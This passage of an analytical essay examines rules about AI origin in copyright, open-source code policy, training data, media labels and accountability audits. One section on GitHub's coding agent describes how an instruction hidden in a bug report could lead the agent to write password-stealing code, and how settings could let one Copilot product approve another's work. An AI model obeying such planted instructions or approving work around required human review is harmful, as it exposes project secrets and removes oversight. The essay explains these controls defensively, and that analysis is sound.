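People can hold copyright in work they make with AI's help. The appeals court didn't have to decide how much AI help rules out copyright, because Thaler had listed only the machine as the author.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares writing a prompt to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, so it doesn't make someone the author of the result. Someone who creatively arranges or substantially changes AI-made material can claim those contributions. Applicants must disclose any AI-made content that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. A general statement is enough, and officials promised in the Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works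 with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* never to demand a detailed spreadsheet of every use of AI.

The U.S. Copyright Office has to ask applicants whether they used AI because it can't tell from the work. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image made in Midjourney, then applied to register it without mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney only because the picture had attracted national media attention, according to its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Allen reported entering at least 624 prompts and retouching the result in Photoshop, but would not reveal the prompts. The Office offered to register his own contributions if he disclaimed the generated image. Allen refused and sued, and the case was still before the court in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*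 (2026). If he wins, prompting may sometimes count as authorship, but the Office will still need to know what the applicant did.

Few applicants are famous enough to be found out this way. Schliep (2026) reports in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* that by April 2026 the Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that include AI-generated material. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, so these registrations amount to roughly 0.4% of the applications since the guidance came out. Either few applicants use AI for more than trivial parts of their work, or many don't disclose it.

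Still, this duty has an advantage over a software project's disclosure rule, because lying becomes riskier as the copyright becomes more valuable. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that hid a reason for refusal. Anyone the owner sues for infringement has a strong motive to look for such a lie and can demand drafts and chat logs as evidence.

An accountability rule wouldn't determine who authored the picture. Allen was quite willing to take responsibility for it, but that doesn't make him its author.

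### Do the rulings justify banning AI code?

QEMU's former ban and NetBSD's rule both rest on legal doubts about AI-written code, which may belong to nobody or to someone other than the contributor.

A project can safely merge code that nobody owns, since it needs nobody's permission, but it may be unable to enforce its license on that code. NetBSD would lose little, because its license has few conditions. QEMU's license, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source. If a model wrote an entire QEMU file, a company might be able to copy that file into a closed product without sharing the source. A 20-line fix written by a model would hardly matter in a large file that people wrote.

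QEMU's "Signed-off-by" line is also a problem, because contributors usually satisfy the certificate behind it by stating that they created the contribution at least in part. Someone who only typed a prompt may not be able to say so truthfully. On this ground, *Thaler* supports requiring real human work in important files, but not refusing everything a model has touched.

The ruling doesn't apply to code that somebody else owns, which is the more serious risk. GitHub's *Application card* warns that the company's cloud agent may produce code that matches or nearly matches public code, even when a customer has chosen to block such matches. Comparing a patch with public code can reveal the similarity but can't prove copying, because two programmers may lawfully write the same lines independently. A project that distributes copied code can infringe copyright without knowing it. A contributor's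 signature lets the project hold that person responsible, but it doesn't make the copied code legal to distribute.

Courts have not settled how often this risk is real. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over Copilot's use of open-source code. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed their claim that Copilot illegally removed copyright information, partly because they had not shown that it reproduced their code identically. The judge let a claim about breaking open-source licenses continue, and the programmers appealed the dismissal. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. Infringement is easier to establish for song lyrics than for code, because much short code is too functional or ordinary for copyright to protect.

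None of these rulings establishes that AI-written code usually infringes anyone's rights, so the legal case for a total ban looks weak. QEMU's new policy of accepting limited, marked changes seems to fit the evidence better, since the developers can find the AI-written code and remove it if a court rules against it. Projects could also scan every patch for matches with public code, which would also catch copying by people but miss code that was rewritten or copied from private sources. NetBSD's stricter rule makes sense for a project that is willing to give up contributions to reduce the risk.

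### Tracing one model's mistakes

Suppose a project accepts 20,000 commits in a year, and one version of one model wrote 3,000 of them. Security researchers then discover that this version often writes login code that accepts expired passwords. The flaw is in 2% of its commits (60) and 0.1% of the others (17). Checking a commit for the flaw takes ten minutes.

| Search | Commits checked | Hours | Flaws found |
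|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 3,333 | 77 |
| All commits by that model version | 3,000 | 500 | 60 |
| The same number at random | 3,000 | 500 | About 12 |
| That version's commits, if only a third have a record | 1,000 | 167 | About 20 |

The project needs to know which model version wrote each commit, and it can't recover that from the code. An accountability rule helps only a little, because the contributor who signed a commit may have left the project, or may have used four models that year and forgotten which wrote what.

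Even incomplete records are useful here, because each recorded commit is a good place to look. But a search limited to those commits misses 40 of the model's 60 flaws, so maintainers can't assume the code is clean afterward. If somebody can describe the flaw precisely enough for an automated tool to find it, the tool should search all 20,000 commits, regardless of who wrote them. Origin matters most for mistakes that only a careful reader would recognize.

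Few projects require contributors to name the model version, but coding tools can keep better records than people do. Since March 2026, every commit by GitHub's cloud agent has contained a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The log shows any matches with public code that Copilot has detected, so it could also help with a copyright complaint.

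Linux kernel developers did a search like this in 2021, but for code from a university rather than from a model. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would notice. In response, the developers re-examined 435 commits from the university. Most were fine, but 39 needed fixing. Email addresses made it easy to list the university's commits, but a search by university address would have missed the deliberately flawed patches, because the researchers had sent them from Gmail accounts under invented names.

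### Training data and model collapse

AI developers also have reason to identify AI-written text, because training a model on earlier models' output can make the new model worse. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose 0.5% of human-written texts mention a certain rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 400 texts that an earlier model wrote. On average two will mention the disease, but there is a 13% chance that none will. If none does, and each later model learns only from the previous one's output, the disease won't reappear in the texts. Each of the 400 texts may be accurate and well written, so checking them one at a time won't reveal that the collection omits the disease.

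Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023 by repeatedly training a small language model on its predecessor's output. After nine rounds, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. But keeping 10% of the original human text in each round prevented most of the damage.

Developers don't normally throw away their old data, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. In a simple statistical model where training on real data gives an error of *E*, the error after *n* rounds is

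- *nE* if each round's output replaces the earlier data
- at most (π²/6)*E*, or about 1.64*E*, if it joins the earlier data.

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original in one case and less than twice the original in the other. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. In a more pessimistic theoretical paper, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even one synthetic example in a thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024) found that checking synthetic examples and discarding bad ones can prevent collapse.

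Models have kept improving rapidly while the web has filled with AI-written text, so collapse doesn't look like an imminent threat, though they might have improved faster on cleaner data. Knott and colleagues themselves point out that carefully chosen AI-made examples can fill gaps in a dataset, and that the danger comes from adding AI content indiscriminately.

Developers therefore have a modest need for marks of AI origin. They can misjudge some texts as long as they keep a reasonable share of human writing, and text from before 2022 gives them a large supply. Naming the publisher wouldn't help them, because a publisher can take responsibility for an article's accuracy without revealing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

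### When people care who made it

In February 2023, administrators at a Vanderbilt University college emailed students about a mass shooting at another university. They credited ChatGPT in a note at the bottom. The message was an ordinary appeal to look after one another, but students were angry and the college apologized. People expect a message of condolence to show that someone made the effort to write it, and editing the text couldn't have met that expectation. The administrators had put their names to the email, so accountability wasn't the problem either.

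Knott and colleagues argue more generally that the reasons for wanting to know whether AI made something don't depend on its quality. Schools, professions and public debate rely on assumptions about human authors, and those assumptions fail when people can deliver work they may not have read.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about forged paintings. Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that a perfect forgery is no worse to look at than the original. Denis Dutton replied in 1979 that a work of art is also a performance, so a forgery misrepresents what somebody achieved. Lessing seems right for someone choosing a picture to decorate a room, but someone who admires a novelist's skill has more reason to agree with Dutton.

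One objection is that audiences' preferences can be mere prejudice. The engineers who thought less of a colleague for using AI also cared about origin, and they judged women more harshly for it than men. Readers might also like to know an author's religion, but that is hardly a reason to make authors disclose it. Another objection is that people already tolerate ghostwriters and speechwriters. This is fair for a politician's speech, which nobody expects the politician to have written alone, but weaker for a love letter, which the recipient expects the sender to have written.

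Enforcement is a more practical difficulty. The EU requires eggs to carry a code showing how the hens lived. A caged hen's egg looks like any other, but the rule works because an inspector can visit the farm. No inspector will check how a novelist wrote a book. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in 2025 that relies on authors' own statements.

A voluntary mark like this, with a penalty for lying, seems better than compulsory disclosure in most cases. Writers who think their readers care can say they wrote the book themselves, and a false statement to customers can already be illegal. Schools don't need to know the origin of every essay if they can test students' understanding directly by questioning them in person.

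Officials running a public consultation need to know how many real people hold a view. AI makes this harder because one person can now generate thousands of different letters, but fake comments were a problem years before ChatGPT. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A rule requiring a real, identifiable person to endorse each comment would have excluded the fake ones, and it would let people use AI to express opinions they actually hold.

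### Rules for an agent's account

Rules about origin are much easier to enforce when a company controls the account an agent uses. GitHub's cloud agent opens pull requests from its own account, and GitHub signs the agent's commits, so nobody has to guess from the code whether the agent wrote it.

GitHub uses a rule about origin to restrict what its coding agent can do. Many projects have workflows, automated jobs that run tests or publish software and may have access to passwords. If the agent changes the code, these jobs don't run until a person with permission to edit the project approves them. Otherwise, a malicious instruction hidden in a bug report could lead the agent to write code that steals a password as soon as the tests run. An accountability rule would be a poor substitute because identifying who was responsible wouldn't undo the theft.

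The agent's identity also affects who can approve its work. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count. Without this rule, a developer could tell the agent what to write, then approve and merge the result with no second person seeing it.

Administrators can loosen these controls. Since March 2026, they have been able to let workflows run without a person's approval, which GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents as trading some security for faster testing. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own agent. In September, it added a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve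 pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can limit this setting to certain files. With both features on, one Copilot product could apparently approve another's work and satisfy a rule that many people assume requires a human.

A company that wants a human decision therefore has to require one explicitly. Charlie Labs' *Repo safety*, documentation for a coding agent, recommends a GitHub rule requiring every pull request to be approved by a team made up only of trusted people. Because the rule checks only the reviewer's identity, it works even if nobody knows that an agent wrote the code.

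Rules that depend on the author's account are easier to avoid. A developer can run an agent on a laptop and submit its work under their own name. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a second reviewer is still necessary. But the workflows may start without anyone's permission, and the commit has no link to a session log.

Employers can recover some of that record. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature that lets some large customers collect the prompts and responses from Copilot sessions on their developers' machines and on GitHub's servers. These records cover only Copilot, so they miss code that a developer pastes in from another company's chatbot.

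## What happens to each kind of rule when most work is partly AI-made?

If a developer pastes in code from a chatbot and then rewrites half of it, even a complete record of the session won't settle whether the result counts as AI-written. Missing records are one of four ways the origin of work can become unclear, and each weakens a different part of a provenance-based rule.

When people and models both work on an artifact, a provenance rule's trigger is hard to apply because "Did AI make this?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer. When nearly everyone uses AI, the trigger is easy to apply, but the consequence is no longer useful. A label doesn't distinguish one artifact from another, and a ban leaves a project with few contributors. When AI work looks like human work, the rule still makes sense, but nobody can enforce it against people who don't disclose their AI use. Even when people do disclose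 it, the disclosure can be lost when their work is copied. If a programmer copies a function into another project, the commit message that disclosed AI use stays behind.

| How origin blurs | Provenance-based rule | Behavior-based rule | Accountability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed work | The trigger has no clear answer | No effect | One person answers for parts a model wrote |
| Nearly universal AI use | The consequence applies to almost everything | There is more to check | People sign for more than they can read |
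| AI work that looks human | Silent users escape | Polish no longer shows what needs checking | Little effect, if the person is identifiable |
| Records lost in copying | Honest disclosures disappear | Tests still work, but deception is harder to judge | The responsible person's name may disappear too |

Lost records matter more for media than for code, because maintainers can still test code. Someone judging whether a video of a speech deceives people has to find out whether the speech took place, and the original recording would help.

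### Commits without signatures

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well a coding agent's work can be identified when the agent doesn't sign it. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, removed the agents' signatures and trained software to pick out the agents' commits. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be AI-made up to 85.9% of the time.

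This would lead to many false accusations, because agents signed only about 6% of the commits. Of the commits that the best detector flagged, 33.2% had agent signatures. Some of the rest may have been unsigned AI work, so the detector may be more accurate than it looks, but nobody can check.

Most of the evidence came from the commit message and the size of the change. At a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. A user could remove that clue by asking for shorter messages. With only the code, the figure of 85.9% fell to 71.6%.

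The study also describes a dispute that no detector could have settled. A maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request with 8,770 new lines on the grounds that it was probably AI-generated. The contributor said AI had only autocompleted code. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

### How common AI use has become

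The best figures for software come from Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, who search GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files and signed commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives their estimate for October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports a repeat count from February, and *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports one from April that adds newer projects.

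| Date of count | Projects | Share with traces of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | All ages | 15–19% |
| February 21, 2026 | 128,018, all ages | 22.2–28.7% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 from the earlier study | 26.5–32.9% |
| Early April 2026 | 12,794 created after August 29, 2025 | 71.8–76.2% |

The lower figure in each April range counts only projects with a visible trace, while the higher one allows for users who turn signatures off. Among new projects with an agent's files, 73% also had signed AI commits. The researchers assumed that agent users without such files sign at the same rate, so the 1,510 new projects they found through commits alone would represent about 2,062 projects.

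Among the new projects with traces, 41% had signs of AI in more than a fifth of their commits and 23% had no identifiable AI commits, so the 76% figure is not the share of new code that AI writes. The sample may also contain too many projects that use agents, because it includes only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars, and agents help people reach those numbers within months.

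Other evidence suggests the count is too low. The median commit the researchers classified as human added 29 lines in new projects, compared with 10 in older ones. Robbes and colleagues suspect hidden AI use, because they find it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more. New projects probably also add more whole files, which could explain part of the difference.

Default settings also affect these counts. Horikawa and colleagues point out that Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. Such a change can look like a change in how many people use AI.

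Video games show a similar rise. Steam, the largest store for PC games, requires developers to disclose certain uses of generative AI. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) describes a community analysis of 63,600 releases, in which the share with a disclosure rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. Developers report their own AI use, so the true share is probably higher.

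### A label on almost everything

Suppose a player has time to examine 20 of every 1,000 new games and wants to start with those that used AI. In January 2024, 17 would have had an AI disclosure, so the player could have examined all of them. In October 2026, 499 would have had one, and the player would need another way to choose 20. As in the earlier model of code review, a common label can't narrow a search much, even if the labeled work is worse.

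People may also stop noticing a label they see everywhere. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects. Because a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary one costs little, many businesses put up warnings as a precaution. A company that makes photo software has a similar reason to label every picture made or edited with its AI.

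For some people, though, an AI label becomes more useful as it spreads. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) reports that some Steam users want a filter that excludes AI games. In January 2024, that filter would have hidden fewer than one new game in 50. Now it would hide about half of them, which would help players who object to AI on principle but do little for those who only want to avoid bad games.

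### More work to check

Behavior-based rules still make sense however many people use AI, but there may be too few people to apply them. GaugeDB's running count, *Steam games with AI disclosures*, lists 30,745 games released so far in 2026 that it has checked, compared with 19,400 for all of 2025. Games with an AI disclosure account for 77% of the increase. This fits the headline finding in GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* that AI games made up 60–90% of the growth in monthly releases. Releases without a disclosure also increased, which suggests that developers would not have made many of the AI games without AI.

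Valve, which runs Steam, tests every game before release. According to VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026), this normally takes three to five days but was taking up to 12 business days in November. Valve blames much of the delay on games that fail and need a second review, not on AI. In response, it now requires all developers to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it. This moves some of the checking to developers without anyone having to ask how they made the game.

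Reviewers of AI research software also have more to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for those without.

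Together, these figures suggest that a contributor's work now gets about as many comments as before, or up to 30% more, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the comment rates include people other than regular contributors. Comments may also have become rarer for harmless reasons, such as more repetitive test code. But they also became rarer on work with no sign of AI, which suggests that the extra volume affects everyone's code, so a special check on AI submissions wouldn't fix the decline.

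### Platforms that changed their rules

AI labels can mislead when work is only partly AI-made, as Meta found in 2024. It began putting "Made with AI" on posts that May, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which presents Meta's own account. Meta's systems relied on marks in the files, but retouching tools added some of the same marks as image generators, so photographs with minor edits also got the label. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes Meta's admission that the labels "weren’t always aligned with people’s expectations".

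The new wording, "AI info", is accurate for a retouched photograph but less informative about an image generated entirely by AI. In September 2024 Meta also moved the notice into a menu for posts that were only edited with AI.

Meta labels images in advertisements if the advertiser created or "significantly edited" them with Meta's own AI tools, but for other companies' tools its rule covers images "created or edited" with AI. This is probably because Meta knows what its own tools did to an image, while a mark from another company may show only that AI was involved. A company that runs the tool can apply a threshold for significant use much more easily than others can.

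Valve narrowed its AI disclosure rule in January 2026. Its *Content Survey* had asked about "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" that developers made with AI's help. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules for how developers must disclose AI* reports that developers no longer have to disclose their use of AI code helpers. As quoted by GosuGamers, the form now covers content that ships with the game and "is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translations. The share of games with a disclosure kept rising even under the narrower rule.

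Valve evaluates finished AI content by the same standards as any other content. But for content that AI generates during play, developers must also describe their safeguards against illegal output, and Valve refuses games that generate adult sexual content this way. The stricter rule makes sense because reviewers can't inspect content that doesn't exist yet.

Google Search moved from a provenance-based rule to a behavior-based one. In March 2024, it replaced the part of its spam policy that singled out automatically generated content with a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers. The policy applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so it prohibits a website from publishing 10,000 worthless articles written by people but allows a useful article written by a model. Google still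 has to judge the pages' purpose, which is harder than counting them.

In September 2025, Spotify set out separate measures for impersonation, spam and disclosure of AI use in music. Its impersonation policy bans imitating an artist's voice without permission. A spam filter targets mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks meant to collect royalties. Musicians can state in the credits whether they used AI for the vocals, instruments or post-production, and Spotify promised not to demote tracks that disclose it. The credits depend on musicians' honesty, but the impersonation and spam measures apply whether or not the credits are accurate.

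Other organizations have become stricter about origin. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it was clearly unreviewed model output. The signs include sentences addressed to the person who wrote the prompt and references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, the editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for basic corrections to an editor's own text and translations that the editor checks. The policy warns against punishing people for their writing style alone. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI in January 2026.

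These differences largely follow from what each organization does. Wikipedia's volunteers must compare claims with sources, so an article that takes a minute to generate can take hours to check. Many of Bandcamp's customers want to support musicians, so they are paying partly for the music's origin. Game players rarely have reason to care who wrote the code that saves their progress, as long as it works.

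### Gene-edited crops

European regulators have faced a similar problem with plants. New genomic techniques make targeted changes to a plant's DNA, some of which could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding. A laboratory may find such a change but be unable to prove how it arose. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to treat plants with only changes of this kind much like conventional ones. Food from these plants won't need a label, but breeders must get a national authority to confirm that a plant qualifies, seed bags must be labeled, a public database will list the plants, and organic farmers may not grow them. Plants with more complex changes stay under the stricter rules for genetically modified organisms, as do plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. The EU thus kept the rule about origin for seeds,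 whose breeders know how they were made, and dropped it for food sold to consumers.

AI companies could likewise keep records of what their models produce, even where readers see no label. But the comparison with plant breeding fails in several ways. A breeder gets one variety confirmed and then sells it many times, while models produce new outputs for more than a billion people. Authorities can compare an edited plant's DNA with its parent's and count the changes, but an essay usually has no parent text to compare it with. The lighter treatment also depends on equivalent plants posing the same risk however breeders made them. An AI-written bug report may be no worse than an identical human one, but sending a project a thousand reports in one night is much easier with AI.

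### Five ways to respond

One response is to raise the threshold, so that a rule applies only to significant AI use. This exempts trivial edits and keeps labels rarer for a while. Meta's ad rule and Godot's 15-line threshold for code both work this way. But someone can make ten small AI edits, each below the threshold, that together change what a photograph shows. A rule could cover the total effect, but then someone would need to keep the original for comparison.

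Grading the degree of AI use is more informative than asking whether AI was used, especially once almost everybody would answer yes. It also requires better records. The EU's Code no longer distinguishes between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content, and a contributor to PicoClaw may struggle to say whether a patch is mostly human work. Spotify's credits avoid much of this difficulty by identifying which parts of a song used AI instead of giving a percentage. A producer knows whether the singer's voice is synthetic, but may not know whether AI made 30% or 60% of the song.

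Exempting whole categories of work requires less judgment than either of these, because it depends on what kind of work AI did, not on how much. The exemption should match the purpose of the rule. Steam's exemption for code suits a notice for players who care about artwork and writing, but it would be wrong for a rule meant to trace security flaws. Even sensible exemptions differ between rules. For example, a developer who has a model translate a game's text must disclose it on Steam, although EU law doesn't require the model's provider to mark translations.

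When AI work is the norm, it may be more practical to certify human work than to label AI work. People can avoid an AI label by saying nothing, but they have to lie to get a "human-made" mark for AI work. The mark is valuable, though, so people whose work doesn't qualify will also want it, and it becomes less reliable as human work becomes rarer.

Suppose that 90% of human authors use a "human-written" mark and 2% of people who publish AI-written books use it dishonestly. If half of 1,000 new books are human-written, 450 marks are true and 10 are false. If only 100 are human-written, 90 marks are true and 18 are false, so one in six marks is false even though the rate of dishonest use hasn't changed. A certifier could ask for drafts, but a model can write those too.

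Certification also doesn't avoid the problem of mixed work. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark allows AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. Not By AI, which offers badges for websites and other work, asks that people create at least 90% of the content. Both need a limit on how much AI is allowed, as a labeling rule does. They also bring more suspicion on honest people who never applied for a mark.

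The remaining option is to make a person answerable for the work and stop asking how much AI they used. This works well for mixed work, but a signature means little if the person signed for more than they could read. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of an AI company's research or software and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI's help. At least one of them would need to understand each important part of the design and how the software behaves. If nobody did, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

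Because the auditors would examine only a sample, the number of audits need not rise with the amount of code. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, audits of ten randomly chosen pieces have an 89% chance of including at least one it doesn't understand, whether the team has produced 500 pieces or 5,000. The audits would be much worse at finding a rare mistake. If one piece in 1,000 contains a dangerous flaw, ten audits have only a 1% chance of including a flawed piece.

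Bodkin and colleagues also recognize that audits could make scapegoats of individual employees, so they would hold the whole team responsible and forbid retaliation against people who fail an audit. That protection would be harder to provide in open source, where a volunteer who can't explain a patch may lose the right to contribute while the company whose model wrote it faces no consequences.
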